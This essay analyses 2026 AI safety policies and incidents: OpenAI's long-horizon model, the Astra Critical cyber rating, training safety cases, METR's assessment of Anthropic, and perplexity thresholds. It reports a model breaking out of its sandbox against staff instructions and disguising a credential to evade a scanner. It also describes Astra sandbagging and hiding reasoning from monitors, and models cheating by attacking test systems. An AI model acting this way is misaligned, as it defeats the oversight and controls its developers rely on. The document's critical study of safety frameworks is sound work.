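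They suggest some promises Anthropic could have kept easily, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases any model above a set level of ability. These suggestions answer Karnofsky's objection fairly well, because a company can promise a board vote without predicting the science of 2028. The promises would also restore part of what thezvi thinks is missing, a required decision before a release.

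In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require it. thezvi expects Anthropic to use competition as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk, and has promised to admit the mistake publicly if the company ever pauses for an extended period when doing so significantly hurts it.

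## July to December 2026: models reach further thresholds

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had misbehaved in ways its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company had trained the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using the model under monitoring, it often kept trying after it met a restriction and looked for ways around it, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

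In one case, the model was working on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but it instead followed the challenge's instructions, which asked for public submissions. It spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its work. In another case, a scanner blocked a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and openly said it was doing so to get past the scanner.

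Short tests can miss such failures. Suppose a model does something unauthorised once in every 1,000 hours of work. In 100 one-hour tests, testers would have about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. If staff gave the model 100 week-long tasks, about 15 would include a violation. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, so the violation rate may be higher in those tasks.

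OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One miss was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. Its low rating was partly due to luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

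The Hugging Face break-in also happened in July, while OpenAI agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### Is planning still not ready for a threshold?

In 2025, OpenAI set no threshold for Long-range Autonomy because its threat models were not mature enough. That reason is weaker now that a model's persistence has led to unauthorised action. Although the incident was harmless, it could not be undone. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries built on it.

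The measurement problem is only partly solved. OpenAI's new tests measure whether a model tends to respect its limits on a long task. A capability threshold would have to be based on how long and difficult a plan the model can carry out, and the July findings don't show what length is dangerous.

OpenAI concluded that tests should match the length of real use. This suggests a threshold under which a company could forbid a model to work unattended for longer than testers have watched it work. The threshold wouldn't measure harm, but anyone with the logs could check whether the company followed it. A company could apply the same rule to weapons misuse by monitoring a user's project over weeks, since someone might spread dangerous work across many questions that each look harmless.

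A planning threshold might not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI already had thresholds for cybersecurity, but at the High level it requires safeguards before deployment, and the incident happened during a test. The stage of development at which a threshold applies can matter as much as the ability it covers.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's Critical level applies during development. The first model to reach it was Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) found that Astra met the threshold.

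A model meets the threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-protected targets, "given only a high level desired goal". The second condition comes close to defining long-horizon planning, but only for cyberattacks.

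Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unknown flaws while doing so. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

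OpenAI's evidence is stronger than any a company has published for a weapons threshold, because the model did the dangerous thing itself on real software. But the evidence covers only a few systems, and OpenAI relied on judgement to conclude that Astra could do the same on "many". All the published examples concern the first condition. The announcement gives no result for the condition closest to planning, a complete attack planned from a single goal, so outsiders can't tell how Astra would do on it.

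| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided or reported |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out the Critical level. It paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's use of tools |
| 18 August | It had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run remained on hold |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
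| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold, and its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | It released Astra |

The 2025 policy called for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The company instead stopped some work and continued other work that met its new standards. OpenAI said the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so the pause can't be attributed entirely to the threshold. When OpenAI formally declared the threshold crossed, it had already restarted the large run and was two days from release.

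OpenAI tightened its controls before it made the formal rating, while it was still in doubt. That order isn't necessarily a fault, because precautions do most good at that stage. But it also means that the rating itself didn't visibly stop anything. The policy allows OpenAI to release a model rated "Critical" if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the use being monitored. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Together, the two steps can take an hour, about as long as the July model took to find a way out of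 its sandbox.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misuse its abilities. It gave models extremely hard security tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, although a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these results come mainly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra otherwise broke fewer restrictions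 than Sol. Even so, the results weaken any future claim that a similar model lacks a dangerous ability because it scored badly on a test.

### What this implies for the Critical weapons level

OpenAI let Astra finish its attacks on test systems, then began reporting the new flaws to the software's maintainers. Nobody could safely collect similar evidence for OpenAI's Critical weapons level, which covers help with highly dangerous novel threats and models that run a whole biological project alone. A weapons tester has to stop well before the end, because a successful demonstration would itself create the danger.

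A company would therefore probably remain unable to rule out a Critical weapons rating, as with Astra's rating on 7 August. If it waited for the kind of proof available for Astra by 1 September, it might never act. The weapons level would be more useful if it specified how much doubt is enough to trigger safeguards.

Short release schedules also limit testing. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after announcing its doubts. The largest laboratory trial of novices, in 2025, took eight weeks, not counting analysis, and tested a much easier threshold. A company that kept to Astra's timetable would have to judge weapons risk mostly from question tests and expert opinion.

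Safeguards designed for cyber risks also don't fully suit biological ones. A model with Astra's cyber abilities can do damage from inside its developer's own network, so isolation and monitoring are central. A model that can design a biological weapon can do much less without people or laboratory equipment to carry out the work. During its development, the larger danger is probably that someone steals it or an employee misuses it. Encrypting saved copies, as OpenAI did for Astra, would matter more than watching for attacks on nearby computers.

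The margin for error after release would also have to be larger. Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol, so the share that gets through fell nearly fivefold. But if each answer that got through were five times as dangerous, the two changes would cancel out, and all the reduction in risk would have to come from other protections, such as separate classifiers and account bans. Nobody can recall a biological agent that has started to spread, whereas software makers can often repair a flaw once they know about it.

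Restricting access is the part of the Astra release that would transfer best to biological abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got the model first, with paying customers due to follow within days. Its strongest cyber abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits also prevent some legitimate defensive work. Restricting biological abilities in the same way would obstruct some medical research, but Anthropic's misuse cases suggest that vetting users may be the only reliable way to separate such research from misuse.

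### Safety cases before training continues

In August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Constantin describes this as a rewrite of a document whose main ideas date from 2023 and no longer fit the company's systems. The rewrite appears unfinished, since OpenAI applied the existing Critical definition to Astra in September and was still working on a framework to codify its new practices at the end of that month.

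On 28 September, during what KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes as the company's second pause in three months, OpenAI published guidelines for one part of the work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power.

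Earlier safety cases mostly concerned release. Making the case before training makes sense after an incident that happened in testing, but it changes the available evidence. The model a training run will produce doesn't exist before the run starts, so nobody can test what it will be unable to do. The developer can test its current version, forecast how much capability the next stage will add, and argue that its controls would work even if the forecast were too low. It then has to repeat this as training continues.

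According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the argument has to cover three layers:

- alignment training, which should make the model less likely to misbehave
- containment, which limits what it can reach if it does
- monitoring, which should catch known kinds of misbehaviour and stop a run automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

Another member of the team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability,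 the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

The dissent report is the best part of this process, because it guards against the one-sided arguments that Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases. The individual vetoes also help, because a doubtful reviewer doesn't have to win a majority. But all the reviewers work for the company and are affected by the pressure of a launch date. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident. The executives told them tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time.

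Dissent reports are also useful only to the extent that their authors are free to write them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they had worked within the company's norms, and warn that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but its main request, that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, is a good one whoever is right about the dismissals.

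The three researchers also ask companies that depend on monitoring not to make models any harder to monitor. If models get better at hiding their reasoning, the monitoring layer weakens and the new safety cases have to rely more on the other two layers.

The three layers address what a model might do during training, not what training might later enable a user to do, and none deals directly with weapons knowledge. A run that greatly improved a model's planning could pass all three and still bring the model much closer to a weapons threshold. The documentation would be more useful if it also forecast which capability thresholds the run might cross, so that testers could prepare.

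OpenAI has since required reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* explained on 18 November. The company can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That makes stopping faster, but people still need time to decide whether to give the order.

### Anthropic's threshold, met on expectation

Unlike Astra's, Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies even if Anthropic only expects AI to double the pace of progress and has not yet observed it. The threshold also includes weapons development among the fields in which automated research would be dangerous. This danger differs from that of a chatbot helping a novice, because the model would do the work of a whole research team and would need to combine technical knowledge with planning over a long project.

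On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

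A doubling by METR's measure doesn't automatically meet the threshold, because progress must also be twice as fast as it would be without AI. Suppose the rate of progress rises from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 70% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.3, so AI has made progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.3). Models also handle well-specified tasks best, so progress on those tasks may overstate overall progress.

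Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. That fits METR's estimate, which is compatible with a speed-up that is large but short of the definition.

Using a forecast gives a company time to prepare, which is the purpose of alert thresholds. But the company makes the forecast itself and could delay it until the consequences were convenient. Anthropic had some reason not to delay its forecast, because a company selling shares can face legal trouble if it leaves out a serious risk. The consequences were also fairly light, since the rewritten policy doesn't require a halt.

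Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. Anthropic thought that publishing the evidence METR found most informative could help other developers speed up, so it redacted most of that evidence. This is a hard problem for any threshold based on research progress, because the best evidence that a company has crossed it may also help competitors cross it. Giving an independent assessor access is a reasonable compromise, as long as the assessor can still publish its disagreements, as METR did.

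The part about weapons development remains untested. A doubling of AI progress shows that models can accelerate one field, where experiments run on computers and give quick results. Weapons research involves physical work and slower feedback, so it may lag far behind. The doubling test would also miss a specialised system that sped up some weapons research without affecting AI progress.

### A shared threshold based on text prediction

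METR could assess Anthropic's progress only because Anthropic let it see internal data. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers adopt common thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants limits on how far future systems can exceed human abilities, which would rise as confidence in safety grew. At each limit, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would be of how well people can monitor the model.

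OpenAI's reason is that a company holding back alone can fall behind its rivals, which is also the reason Anthropic gave for weakening its own commitments. A shared rule removes much of that disadvantage if every company follows it.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options.

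Perplexity is useful because developers can measure it early, before a model has learned to refuse questions, and because it has no pass mark that a model could exceed without anyone noticing. The score also improves when training methods do, so it doesn't go out of date the way legal thresholds based on computing power do.

Perplexity scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, because models divide text into pieces in different ways. Suppose two models each give the same passage a probability of 1 in 4,096. One divides it into three pieces and has a perplexity of 16, since 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096. The other divides it into four pieces and has a perplexity of 8, since 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096. Their predictions are equally good, yet a threshold that applies below 10 would cover only the second. Developers could fix this by measuring uncertainty per character. They would also need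 a common set of text that no model had trained on, whereas OpenAI's published scores are for its own code.

A harder problem is that perplexity is a poor measure of the two abilities that matter most here. Reinforcement learning and better software around a model can let it make much longer plans without improving its text prediction. Removing dangerous biology from the training data would make a model much less useful to someone seeking a weapon, but could barely change its average score on ordinary text. Like training compute, perplexity therefore works better as a signal to start testing than as a measure of danger.

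Models might also reach a perplexity limit with little warning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that prediction error, from which perplexity is derived, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Models could reach a limit within months even if it seemed several years away on the older trend.

The proposal leaves open the two most important decisions, which are the figure for the first limit and the evidence needed to pass the monitoring check. The second matters for releases like Astra, which OpenAI reported was harder to monitor than its predecessor but released anyway. Only a strict check could have delayed that release. Developers would also have to agree on who reviews the evidence and who can order a pause, and a company that disagreed could still refuse to join.
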